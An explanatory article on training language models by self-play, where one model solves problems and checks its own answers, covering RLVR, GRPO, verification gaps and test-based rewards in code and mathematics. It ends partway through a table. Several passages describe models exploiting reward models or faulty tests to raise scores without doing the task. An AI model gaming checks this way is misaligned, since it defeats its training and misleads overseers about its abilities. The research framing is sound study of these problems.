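# Language models that train by solving and checking their own work: why this succeeds in code and mathematics and struggles in science

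## What it means for one model to solve and to check

Solver-verifier self-play is a method of training large language models in which one model writes answers to problems and also writes or carries out checks on those answers. Researchers then train the model on the results, hoping it improves at both jobs. The method is attractive because models usually learn reasoning from problems whose answers people have written and confirmed, and these are expensive and limited in supply. Most of the work so far concerns programming and mathematics, where a computer can often settle whether an answer is right. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* and found few studies of tasks such as creative writing or scientific hypotheses, whose results a computer cannot verify.

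### How reinforcement trains a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It produces an answer by drawing one token after another from those probabilities, so asking the same question again usually produces a different answer. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers called weights, which training changes.

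Reinforcement learning uses the variation between sampled answers. For each question, the model produces several answers, some procedure scores them, and a small change to the weights makes the high-scoring answers more probable and the low-scoring ones less so. Nobody has to show the model a good answer, but the model must sometimes produce one, because otherwise there is nothing to reinforce.

The Chinese company DeepSeek described one such loop in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the model wrote 16 answers. Each answer $i$ earned a reward $r_i$, and the training algorithm, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), converted the reward into an "advantage":

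$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

A positive advantage pushes the probability of that answer up and a negative one pushes it down. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage rises to about +3.9, so rare successes get the strongest push. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. To keep the steps small, training clips how much a single update can gain by shifting an answer's probability, and penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy.

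DeepSeek ran this loop on a model that had not yet seen worked solutions from human annotators. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Everything here hangs on the score. In the older practice a second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict which answers people would prefer, and its prediction was the score. *Tulu 3* (2024) replaced the reward model with a simple function that pays a fixed amount for a verifiably correct answer and zero for anything else. It also gave the method its name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, write the quantity that RLVR maximises as

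$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^\star)\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, r(y, y^\star)\,\right]$$

Here $D$ is a set of questions $x$ with reference answers $y^\star$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, which produces the answer $y$. The goal is for the model to be right as often as possible on questions whose answers people already know.

For a competition problem, the reference answer is a number, which is easy to compare with the model's answer. A stored answer would be little use for a programming task, since many different programs are correct. For those tasks DeepSeek used an outside checker, a program that decides correctness independently of the model, which compiled each submission and ran it on predefined tests. In both cases, people must supply the questions and either the answers or the tests. DeepSeek chose these checks over a reward model for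 reasoning tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit reward models in long training runs, raising the score without doing the task better. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that RLVR still has a weakness, because an answer can pass the check and be wrong, for example when the tests cover too few cases.

### One set of weights in several roles

Self-play is meant to replace some of that human material with the model's own output. One model can fill several roles because its output depends on the prompt, and each role is defined by a kind of prompt and a kind of reward. As solver, the model writes a candidate answer, program or proof. As verifier, it judges an answer, or writes tests or other procedures for judging it. As proposer, it writes problems for the solver.

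*Learning to Solve and Verify* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes Sol-Ver, a system that trains a single model to write both programs and tests. One small example task is to write a function that takes a whole number of seconds and returns the number of minutes, ignoring any seconds left over.

- The proposer's prompt holds a random snippet of code and a request for a self-contained programming problem inspired by it. The output is the task just described.
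- The solver's prompt holds the task and the function's name and arguments. A correct output needs one line of arithmetic: divide the seconds by 60 and drop the remainder.
- The verifier's work takes two prompts. One asks for inputs worth trying, including awkward cases. The other asks what a correct program should return for each input, with the reasoning written out first. The output is a test, such as "3,781 seconds should give 63".

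A Python interpreter then runs the program on the test and compares the two numbers.

For 3,781 seconds, the model's test expected 3 minutes after the first round of training, 61 after the second, and the correct 63 only after the third. A correct program would have failed both of the earlier tests. A program that wrongly returned the minutes past the hour would have passed every test shown from the first round, because 3,781 seconds is one hour, three minutes and one second. When a program and a test disagree, either could be wrong. Lin and colleagues draw many programs and tests, and where at least one program passes all the tests, they treat the passing programs and the tests as correct. This is sensible but can fail, because the same model writes both and may misunderstand the task the same way each time.

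Tests are only one form a check can take. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses one base model as both solver and verifier by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before each question. Its verifier labels candidate answers as better or worse.

Systems differ in how much the roles share weights. In the coding experiments of *CompassPlay* (2026), the proposer and the solver are the same network. Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) also started with a single network in *Test-Time Self-Play*, but training the two roles pushed the shared weights in conflicting directions, so the researchers froze the shared model and gave each role its own small set of added trainable weights.

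### Three arrangements that share a name

Papers use "self-play" for systems that differ in what the model learns to do and in what decides whether it succeeded. *Adversarial Closed-Loop Curriculum for Evolving Role-Playing Agents* (2026), for instance, describes both coder-tester and proposer-solver systems as a generator paired with a verifier. "Verifier" is also ambiguous, since it means a language model in some papers and an ordinary program in others. It is clearer to use "verifier" only for the model's role and to call the program an outside checker.

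**Solver with verifier.** The model learns both to answer and to check. Sol-Ver is one example. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is another, and trains one model to write both programs and tests. Training the two roles together is called co-evolution. In Sol-Ver, programs and tests select each other's training examples. In the system of Wang and colleagues, programs are rewarded for passing a separate set of tests known to be correct, while the model's own tests are rewarded for passing correct programs and failing wrong ones. The programs therefore help set the reward for the model's tests, but those tests don't affect the reward for the programs. *Sci-CoE* (2026) applies co-evolution to science, where the verifier writes strategies for checking an answer instead of tests.

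**Proposer with solver.** The model learns to pose problems and solve them, but an outside checker judges the answers, so the model gets no training in checking. In *CompassPlay*, the proposer writes a task and the solver makes $k$ attempts. A Python interpreter or the compiler of the proof language Lean 4 marks each attempt 0 or 1, and that mark is the solver's reward. The average mark is the solve rate $s$. A common reward for the proposer is $1-s$, provided that $s$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, so harder tasks bring a higher reward as long as the solver sometimes succeeds. This condition matters because, under GRPO, a task that the solver always or never solves produces no advantage for any answer. *Absolute Zero* follows the same plan. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) does too, despite its title, because it leaves verification to Verus, a tool that checks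 Rust programs against a formal specification.

*Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses one three-billion-parameter model as proposer, solver and judge. The judge scores answers from 1 to 10 without a reference answer, and its score makes up half of the solver's reward. The proposer gains when the solver's scores are low. The judge itself is rewarded only for giving a score in the required format, whether or not the score is accurate, so any improvement in its judging has to come indirectly, through the weights it shares with the solver.

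Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) also train the judge in *J-Zero*, where it is a separate model. They argue that a frozen judge limits how far the solver can improve, because once the solver's answers meet every standard the judge can apply, the scores no longer separate better answers from worse ones. To avoid training the judge on its own opinions, they use pairs of answers and presume which is better from how each was produced. For example, they rank the solver's answer above the proposer's attempt at the same task because only the solver has been trained to answer.

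Solver-verifier self-play strictly refers to the pair in which the model makes its own checks. This pair raises the hardest question, which is whether a model can detect an error that the same weights produced. Proposer-solver systems are a useful comparison because they also let the model generate its own material but use a program to judge the answers, so they show what self-play can do when the checking is sound. Wilf and colleagues give another reason to consider the two together. A solver can learn to exploit a faulty check, and because the solve rate guides the choice of new problems, the fault then affects the curriculum as well as the answers. In the three-role systems, by contrast, a model's opinion replaces the program.

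### Where the final verdict comes from

Each of these systems has a final way of deciding whether an answer earns a reward. It can be an interpreter, a proof checker, a judge or a vote. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) uses a vote when checking an answer is about as hard as producing it. The solver answers many times, and the most common answer counts as correct.

| Source of the verdict | Example | How it can mislead |
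|---|---|---|
| Program execution | Lin and colleagues: an interpreter runs the model's programs on the model's tests | The tests cover few inputs or expect the wrong output |
| Proof checker | Wilf and colleagues: Verus accepts or rejects a program with its proof | The specification differs from what its writer meant, or the checker rejects a correct program |
| Vote among answers | *Self-Questioning Language Models*: the majority answer counts as right | Most of the samples share a mistake |
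| Model judge | Chen and colleagues: a model scores each answer from 1 to 10 | The judge misses errors or favours a style |
| Physical experiment | A laboratory makes a proposed compound and measures its properties | Results are slow, costly and noisy |

The rows overlap somewhat. When the model writes the expected output, as in the minutes task, the verdict still depends partly on the model's judgment, even though an interpreter runs the code. *Absolute Zero* avoids this in its simplest type of task. The proposer writes a program and an input, Python runs the program to get the true output, and the solver predicts that output.

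Model judges also tend to replace experiments, because experiments take a lot of time and resources. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) trains a model to propose improvements to the training of other language models. This experimental science needs no laboratory, but each verdict still takes a full training run. The researchers therefore had a frozen language model predict the gain from records of past experiments. A reward now takes one model call, and the source of the verdict has moved up a row in the table, from experiment to model judge, although the records still tie the judge to real measurements.

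### Games, where the rules decide

Self-play came to language models from board games. Gerald Tesauro trained a backgammon program, TD-Gammon, at IBM in the early 1990s by having it play against itself. The 1993 version had played 1.5 million games and was slightly weaker than the best human players. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that was given only the rules and started from random play. Within 24 hours it played chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) at a superhuman level.

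AlphaZero has something like a verifier inside it. For any position, its network outputs probabilities for the possible moves and an estimate $v$ of how the game will end. When the game is over, the rules score the final position as $z$, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Training reduces the squared error $(z-v)^2$ and shifts the move probabilities towards the choices made by a search through possible continuations. At the start of training $v is useless, but this does little harm because every finished game supplies a $z$ that the network can influence only by playing better. A language model can produce a $v$ for its own explanation of why a drug fails in some patients, but it has no equivalent of $z$ to correct that estimate.

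The rules of a game also supply the practice material. The opponent is a copy of the player, so the difficulty rises with the player's strength, and a simulator can set up any position on demand. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) observes that language models, by contrast, learn mostly from prompts that people write. The proposer role partly fills this gap, since a model can write endless problems, but it does not supply the missing $z$.

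One response is to keep the games, as *GameSmith* (2026) does. Its language model invents new two-player games inside templates with fixed scoring code, so inventing a game gives it no control over who wins. Learning from a larger model's play raised a four-billion-parameter model's average over 13 benchmarks from 45.5 to 62.5, and self-play then raised it to 64.9. Skill at games therefore transfers to other reasoning, although most of this gain came from learning from the larger model.

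A formal proof comes closest to a game's final position, because a proof checker applies fixed rules to a finished object. A program comes fairly close if its tests are good. Scientific discovery is much less similar. Yu and colleagues note that its feedback is sparse and late, and that the standards for judging a result may become clear only after extensive experimentation. By then, a training loop like DeepSeek's would have needed many thousands of judgments.

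## Theory: when a model's own checks carry usable information

A language model that grades its own answers can use only the question and its own weights. Self-checking can still help, because a model that usually gives a wrong answer may identify the right one when it appears among its samples. Researchers can measure how well a model does this on a given task, and they can use simple probability to work out when a set of unreliable checks will favour right answers over wrong ones.

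### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, split self-improvement into three steps. A model samples answers, a checker scores them, and training moves the model towards the answers with high scores. Their measure isolates the second step. Let $A(f)$ be the average quality of model $f$'s answers, which is simply its accuracy when an answer counts as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. A checker $g$ gives each answer a score $\hat{u}_g$, and a function $w$ turns that score into a weight. Write $f[w(\hat{u}_g)]$ for the model's answers after this reweighting. The generation-verification gap is

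$$\text{gap}(f,g) = A\big(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]\big) - A(f)$$

This is how much the answers improve when the checks select among them, before any training. In self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model.

The simplest weighting keeps the answers that the checker accepts and drops the rest. Suppose that a fraction $a$ of the answers to a question are right, and that the checker accepts a share $T$ of the right answers and a share $F$ of the wrong ones. The gap for that question is then

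$$\frac{aT}{aT+(1-a)F} - a \;=\; \frac{a(1-a)\,(T-F)}{aT+(1-a)F}$$

If 40% of the answers are right and the checker accepts 80% of the right ones ($T$) and 50% of the wrong ones ($F$), accuracy among the accepted answers is about 51.6%, a gap of 11.6 points. The sign of the gap depends only on $T-F$, unless the answers are all right or all wrong, in which case selection can't change the accuracy and the gap is zero. A checker that accepts everything never rejects a right answer, but its gap is also zero because $T$ and $F$ are both 1.

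A model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the room left for improvement. In the example, the model gains 11.6 of a possible 60 points, so the relative gap is about 19%.

Measuring the gap before training avoids crediting checking with gains that have another source. When Song and colleagues trained two of their models on selected answers, accuracy rose above that of the selected answers themselves, because the models had learned to put their answers in the required format.

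### Where the gap appears

Song and colleagues tested base models (models not yet trained to act as assistants) from the Qwen, Llama and Yi series. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and checked each answer once. One kind of check scored an answer by the probability the model gave to the word "Correct". In another, the model reasoned in writing before giving a verdict or a mark out of ten. The table shows accuracy and then the gap, both in percentage points, for four sizes of Qwen-2. The trivia column uses the single-word check, and the other columns use written reasoning.

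| Parameters | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Trivia (Natural Questions) | 4×4 Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.2, gap 0.2 | 6.5, gap −0.1 | 0.7, gap −0.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.8, gap 1.3 | 13.9, gap 0.0 | 0.6, gap 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 76.4, gap 2.4 | 29.1, gap 0.8 | 2.1, gap −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 81.7, gap 2.5 | 41.5, gap 0.3 | 8.8, gap 17.0 |

In mathematics, most models had a positive gap, and with written reasoning the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining computation. The smallest models were the exception. Qwen-1.5 with half a billion parameters solved 11% of the GSM8K problems, but six of its eight checking setups lowered accuracy and the other two raised it by less than half a point.

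On Sudoku, only the largest models benefited, with accuracy rising by between 50% and 300%, even though checking a solution is much easier than finding one, at least for large grids. Song and colleagues suggest that most models have seen plenty of mathematics being checked in their training data but little Sudoku, and that the smaller ones can't work out how to check it. A language model may therefore be unable to perform a check that is easy for a short computer program.

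When Song and colleagues had one model check another's answers, the gap widened with a stronger checker and narrowed with a stronger solver, because a strong solver's remaining errors are harder to spot.

### Recognising a fact and recalling it

Song and colleagues suggest that the gaps on trivia are near zero because a model either learned the fact or did not, and checking gives it no other way to find the answer. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that the picture is more complicated than this. They taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, using ten differently worded sentences for each. They then asked the models to state each fact, confirm it, and reject a false version.

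The models learned to check invented facts before they could state them. For a while, their checks were well above chance while almost all their answers were wrong. With more training, the two abilities usually converged. Further training on unrelated facts separated them again, because the models lost the ability to state the invented facts faster than the ability to recognise them. When the researchers changed the answer to a fact, the models began stating the new answer but still accepted the old one as well.

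Commercial models show a similar gap. When asked for basketball scores from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. When checking scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of false ones. Davidson and colleagues argue that Song and colleagues saw no gap because their models had already learned the trivia thoroughly. This explanation is hard to reconcile with those models' accuracy of 41.5%, unless they had learned each fact either well enough to state it or not at all.

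A second difference between the studies, which probably matters more, is that Davidson and colleagues mostly asked models to reject false answers supplied by the researchers, whereas Song and colleagues' models had to reject their own mistakes. If GPT 5.4 could judge its own basketball answers as well as it judged the supplied ones, filtering would raise its accuracy from 50% to about 87%. But a model already gives its own wrong answers a high probability, so they should be harder for it to reject than a score that someone else made up. Davidson and colleagues did not test best-of-N selection (drawing N answers and keeping the one that scores highest on the checks), so the 87% remains hypothetical.

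### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that self-improvement makes a model's existing knowledge easier to reach. They accept the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory under which processing data cannot add information about its source. A model can quickly compute the probability it gives to any complete response. Finding the response with the highest probability is much harder, because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length. A model may therefore give a correct response the highest probability and still seldom produce it.

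Huang and colleagues call the remedy sharpening: shifting the model's output towards the responses that it rates highest. The rating is a "self-reward" $r_{\text{self}}$, computed from the original model $\pi_{\text{base}}$ alone. Their theory mostly uses the simplest one, the log-probability of the whole response. One way to sharpen is to draw $N$ responses to each prompt, keep the one with the highest self-reward, and train on those. Another is reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the original model. Its ideal result is

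$$\pi^\star(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r_{\text{self}}(y\mid x)/\beta} \;=\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, sharpening squares each probability and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If a model gives three possible responses to a question probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, sharpening changes these to about 66%, 24% and 11%. Accuracy on the question rises by 16 points if the first response is right, but falls by 6 if the second is. Sharpening helps overall only if the responses a model rates highly tend to be right.

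Huang and colleagues drew 50 responses from each of seven models on six tasks and kept the most probable one. This often beat greedy decoding, which builds a single response by always taking the most probable next token.

The theory also requires coverage, which means the original model must give good responses enough probability for sampling to find them. If one response in a thousand is good, 50 samples have only about a 5% chance of containing one. Huang and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning can in principle overcome poor coverage by deliberately exploring unusual responses, but that training on the best of $N$ samples cannot when the number of samples per prompt is fixed.

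### Why the gains level off

If training closes the distance between what a model produces and what it would select, there should be less to gain each time. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, turned this into equations. They let $U_s$ be the model's average uncertainty about an answer it samples, and $U_v$ its average uncertainty about the answer its own checks select from $N$ samples. Uncertainty here is the negative log-probability, so lower is better. The gap is $G = U_s - U_v$, and they assume that it drives both quantities down:

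$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha\,(kG-b), \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta\,(kG-b), \qquad \alpha > \beta$$

Here $\beta$ is a rate of learning, unrelated to the penalty in the previous formula. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $dG/dt = -(\alpha-\beta)(kG-b)$. The gap therefore shrinks exponentially towards $b/k$, where the solver stops improving. A larger initial gap produces a better solver at the end.

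Over ten rounds of training, an exponential curve explained more than 90% of the variation in the uncertainty of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, while the model's accuracy on the GSM8K training problems rose from 73.4% to 88.5%. The close fit is limited support for the theory, because Sun and colleagues chose the equations for their shape rather than deriving them from how networks learn, and many processes that level off look roughly exponential. Training also directly minimises $U_v$, so uncertainty would fall even if the model were growing more confident in wrong answers, and the argument therefore depends on the rise in accuracy.

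Song and colleagues found that progress ended even sooner in repeated training on GSM8K, where the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. They also measured how often at least one of $k$ samples was right. Training raised this rate for small $k$ but lowered it for large $k$, so the models were losing some rare correct answers. The loss disappeared when the researchers checked samples against the true answers, but it returned when a 72-billion-parameter model checked the work of a 7-billion-parameter one. On some questions the stronger model accepted a wrong answer, and training then reinforced that answer.

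*A Task-centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* describes an opposing effect. As a model improves, more of its answers pass the check, so each round supplies more training data. This can sustain progress for some time, but the analysis predicts that progress eventually levels off.

A better source of answers can raise the highest accuracy a model reaches through self-training. Sun and colleagues replaced some of the answers the model had selected itself with answers from the much larger DeepSeek-V3. For Llama-3.2-3B, this raised final accuracy on the MATH dataset of competition problems from 49.2% to 52.5%. It gave no improvement on GSM8K, because the small model had already reached 88.7% alone and DeepSeek-V3 scored only 91.2%.

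### When more tests make the ranking worse

A model that checks programs by writing tests can write many of them. Wang and colleagues, whose system trains one model to write both programs and tests, worked out when the number of tests can make up for their low quality.

Take one right program and one wrong program, run both on $m$ tests, and prefer the one that passes more. Each test is correct with probability $p_u$. The right program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one, because a wrong test expects the wrong output. The wrong program passes a correct test with probability $p_{01}$ and a wrong test with probability $p_{00}$. A single test can separate the programs in two ways:

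- The test is correct and the wrong program fails it. The right program gains a point, with probability $p_u(1-p_{01})$.
- The test is wrong and the wrong program passes it. The wrong program gains a point, with probability $(1-p_u)\,p_{00}$.

In all other cases the programs tie. The right program's average lead per test is therefore

$$\mu = p_u(1-p_{01}) - (1-p_u)\,p_{00}$$

By the law of large numbers, the lead divided by $m$ approaches $\mu$ as the tests accumulate. If $\mu$ is positive, the right program almost certainly ends up ahead. If $\mu$ is negative, the wrong one does, and if $\mu$ is zero the ranking becomes a coin toss. Here are two invented cases:

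| | Good tests | Poor tests |
|---|---|---|
| Test is correct ($p_u$) | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| Wrong program passes a correct test ($p_{01}$) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Wrong program passes a wrong test ($p_{00}$) | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Average lead ($\mu$) | 0.56 − 0.02 = 0.54 | 0.165 − 0.27 = −0.105 |
| Wrong program leads after 1 test | 2% | 27% |
| Wrong program leads after 16 tests | under 0.1% | about 67% |
| Wrong program leads after 100 tests | under 0.1% | about 94% |

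In the second case, most of the tests are correct and the ranking still gets worse as more arrive. Rearranging $\mu > 0$ shows why:

$$p_u > \frac{p_{00}}{1-p_{01}+p_{00}}$$

For the poor tests, the threshold is two thirds, so 55% is not enough. For the good tests, it is one eighth. A set of mostly wrong tests can still rank programs properly, as long as wrong programs rarely pass the wrong tests.

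Wang and colleagues also prove that when $\mu$ is positive, the right program leads with probability at least $1-e^{-\mu^2 m/8}$. This bound is very loose. For the good tests, it gives only 44% after 16 tests, while the true probability is above 99.9%.

The proof assumes that the tests are independent and that the three probabilities are the same for all of them. This is reasonable for a single problem, since the model samples each test separately, but the probabilities can differ greatly between problems. If a model misreads a problem, many of its tests will be wrong, and its wrong programs will pass them because they contain the same misreading, as could happen in the minutes task described earlier. So $\mu$ can be well above zero on average over a benchmark but negative on the problems that the model misunderstands, where extra tests do harm. Wang and colleagues also warn about problems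 with only two possible outputs, such as yes and no, because a program and a test that are both wrong about the same input must then agree.

### The same condition in training

The quantity $\mu$ equals the $T-F$ of the generation-verification gap. A correct program passes a randomly chosen test with probability $T = p_u$, and an incorrect one passes with probability $F = p_u p_{01} + (1-p_u)p_{00}$, so the difference is $\mu$. Statisticians call $T-F$ Youden's index and write it $J$.

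The index also governs reinforcement learning with an unreliable checker. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO with rewards of 0 and 1. They found that the average advantage of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $p$ is the probability of a wrong answer and $\eta$ the learning rate, then

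$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

When $J$ is positive, wrong answers become steadily rarer, and noise in the checks only slows the process. Wrong answers come to dominate if $J$ is negative. Rad and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model to write Python using deliberately corrupted rewards, and, as predicted, accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative.

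*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on checking errors, states that this kind of result assumes the chance that a check makes an error depends only on whether the answer is right. Added random noise satisfies this assumption, but real checks often don't. Suppose the tests accept 90% of right programs and 40% of wrong ones, so $J$ is 0.5, but one kind of wrong program passes every time. That kind gets a higher average reward than right programs, so training will favour it even though $J$ is positive overall.

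Evidence from test suites with natural gaps falls between these possibilities. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports training runs with three model families. Wrong programs that passed the tests did not become more common in any family, which agrees with the theory. But their share fell in only one family and stayed level in the other two, whereas the theory predicts that they would eventually disappear. The errors were also concentrated on particular tasks, which an average over all tasks hides.

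### Errors that the checks share

Instead of writing many tests, a model can judge the same answer many times and average the verdicts. Let each verdict be wrong with probability $e$, and let $r$ be the correlation between the errors of any two verdicts. The variance of a single error is $e(1-e)$, and the covariance of two errors is $r\,e(1-e)$. Adding up the $M$ variances and $M(M-1)$ covariances and dividing by $M^2$ gives the variance of the average:

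$$\text{Var} = \frac{e(1-e)}{M}\,\big[\,1+(M-1)\,r\,\big]$$

With $e = 0.3$ and $M = 16$, the correlation makes a large difference.

| Correlation $r$ | Variance of the average | Standard deviation | Worth how many independent verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.013 | 0.11 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 0.112 | 0.33 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 0.210 | 0.46 | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of verdicts is worth only two independent ones.

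If a checker has a 30% chance of error on every answer, independently each time it checks, a majority of 16 verdicts will be wrong on fewer than 3% of answers. Another checker might also have a 30% error rate because it is always wrong about the same 30% of answers and always right about the rest. Its verdicts are perfectly correlated, so the majority will be wrong on 30% of answers regardless of the number of verdicts. Averaging reduces the error that varies between verdicts but leaves any bias they share, and the growing number of agreeing verdicts can make a wrong one look well supported.

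Language models seem to resemble the second checker. Song and colleagues had models judge the same answer 64 times, and the larger models' verdicts hardly varied for most answers. Changing the method of checking worked better than repeating it. Scores from single-word checks and from written reasoning were only weakly correlated, and keeping only the answers that passed both often widened the gap. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2, the single-word check alone gave a gap of 5.3 points, a mark out of ten gave 2.8, and the two together gave 7.7.

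Using a second model should make the checks more independent, though not completely independent. Davidson and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 on past stock-market prices. Both were more than 90% accurate, but their errors coincided at over twice the rate expected by chance. If each model erred on 10% of questions and the errors coincided at exactly twice the chance rate, the correlation between their errors would be about 0.11. Repeated verdicts from a single model are likely to have a much higher correlation.

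### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei proposed as a general rule that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. He also predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He uses "easy to verify" to mean five things.

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes no more than a few seconds.
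3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The result of the check tracks the true quality of the solution closely.
5. The check can rank solutions by how good they are, beyond passing or failing them.

Wei's example of a task that meets all five is finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side 1. A program can immediately measure any proposed arrangement, and a smaller outer hexagon is always better. Google's AlphaEvolve has worked on problems of this type by proposing and testing a long series of candidates.

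The second and third conditions concern how many verdicts a training run can obtain, and the fourth requires a $J$ close to 1. The fifth matters because GRPO learns nothing from a question when every answer gets the same reward. Wei notes that most benchmarks don't meet the fifth condition, but that averaging pass-or-fail results over many questions partly makes up for this.

The evidence for this rule is too limited to call it a law. Wei's main evidence is that AI has so far solved most benchmarks and that nearly all popular ones meet the first four conditions. But he also observes that a benchmark that didn't meet those conditions would be unlikely to become popular, so there are few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison. The rule is still useful as a list of what a training signal needs. Wei also notes that people can make a task easier to verify by doing work in advance, such as preparing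 an answer key or a thorough set of tests.

### Is checking really easier than solving?

Much of the work on self-improvement starts from the idea that checking a solution is easier than finding one. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) gives a typical argument. To solve a reasoning problem, a model must find a whole chain of deductions from the premises to the conclusion, but to check a solution it only has to confirm that each step is valid.

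Computer scientists have a related conjecture, that P differs from NP. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, and the conjecture is that some of them cannot be solved quickly. Critics reply that the comparison is circular, because NP contains only problems with easy checks and so cannot show that checking is easy in general. Outside NP, checking can be harder than solving. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it stops. In Wei's everyday examples, checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it, and proposing a new diet takes a moment but finding out whether it is good for people takes years.

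Defenders answer that a checker can demand more than the answer itself. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but confirming that the product has exactly two prime factors is hard unless the solver also supplies the factors. Someone who wants a program that stops can likewise reject any program unless it is obvious that it will stop. Similarly, a security flaw in a large program may be hard to find, but once someone points it out, others can usually confirm it.

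This reply works well when the solver can supply evidence that is easy to judge. It works less well for claims that something is absent. Confirming a reported flaw is easy, but confirming that a program has no flaws means considering every possible input. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it rewards any answer that passes the check, including those with faults the check misses.

When a model checks an answer by solving the problem again and comparing the results, it will often make the same mistake again, and the comparison then confirms a wrong answer. A more formal defence, that checking can never be harder than solving, relies on this method, so it gives little support to self-play.

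Part of the disagreement comes from using "checking" for two different tasks. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) separates judging a given answer from listing every acceptable answer in advance. Listing is itself a kind of generation, and models doing it leave out valid answers without any sign that the list is incomplete. The same paper discusses an earlier study in which models were better at writing the expected result of a software test than at judging which expected results were correct, the opposite of the usual pattern.

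Writing tests for a program lies between the two jobs. The model has to produce the test, but Wang and colleagues point out that it can choose a simple input and work out the correct output by hand, without knowing how to solve the problem in general. Simpler inputs raise $p_u$, the chance that a test is correct, but they also raise $p_{01}$, the chance that a wrong program passes it.

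## Experiments in code: running solutions against self-written tests

CURE, a system built by Wang and colleagues, trains one model to write both programs and tests. It runs every program on every test in an interpreter and computes the rewards from the resulting table of passes and failures. Other systems differ in how much correct material people must supply and in whether they use one model or two.

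### The pass-fail table

For each training problem, CURE goes through these steps:

1. The model writes 16 programs.
2. Given a different prompt, it writes 16 unit tests, each made of an input and the expected output. The prompt tells it to choose an input it can handle, and to change the input if it is unsure of the output.
3. An interpreter runs every program on these tests and on a further set of tests supplied with the problem.
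4. Each program earns a point for every supplied test it passes. A program that passes all of them counts as right, and any other counts as wrong.
5. Each of the model's own tests earns a reward that depends on which programs passed it.
6. Training normalizes the rewards and updates the weights, first on the programs and then on the tests.

The method requires people to supply correct tests but not a correct program, which is why Wang and colleagues describe it as free of ground-truth code.

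The reward for a test $k$ is simple once the programs have been sorted. Let $W$ be the number of wrong programs and $w_k$ the number of them that pass the test. Then

$$R_k = \begin{cases} W - w_k & \text{if every right program passes test } k\\ -\,w_k & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A test that accepts every correct program gains a point for each wrong program it rejects, while a test that rejects a correct program loses a point for each wrong program it accepts. The score divided by $W$ estimates $\mu$, the average lead that a test gives a correct program.

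Here are four invented programs for the minutes task described earlier. A and B correctly divide the seconds by 60 and drop the remainder. C wrongly returns the minutes past the hour, and D wrongly rounds to the nearest minute.

| Test | A (right) | B (right) | C (wrong) | D (wrong) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,650 seconds should give 60 | pass | pass | fail | fail | +2 |
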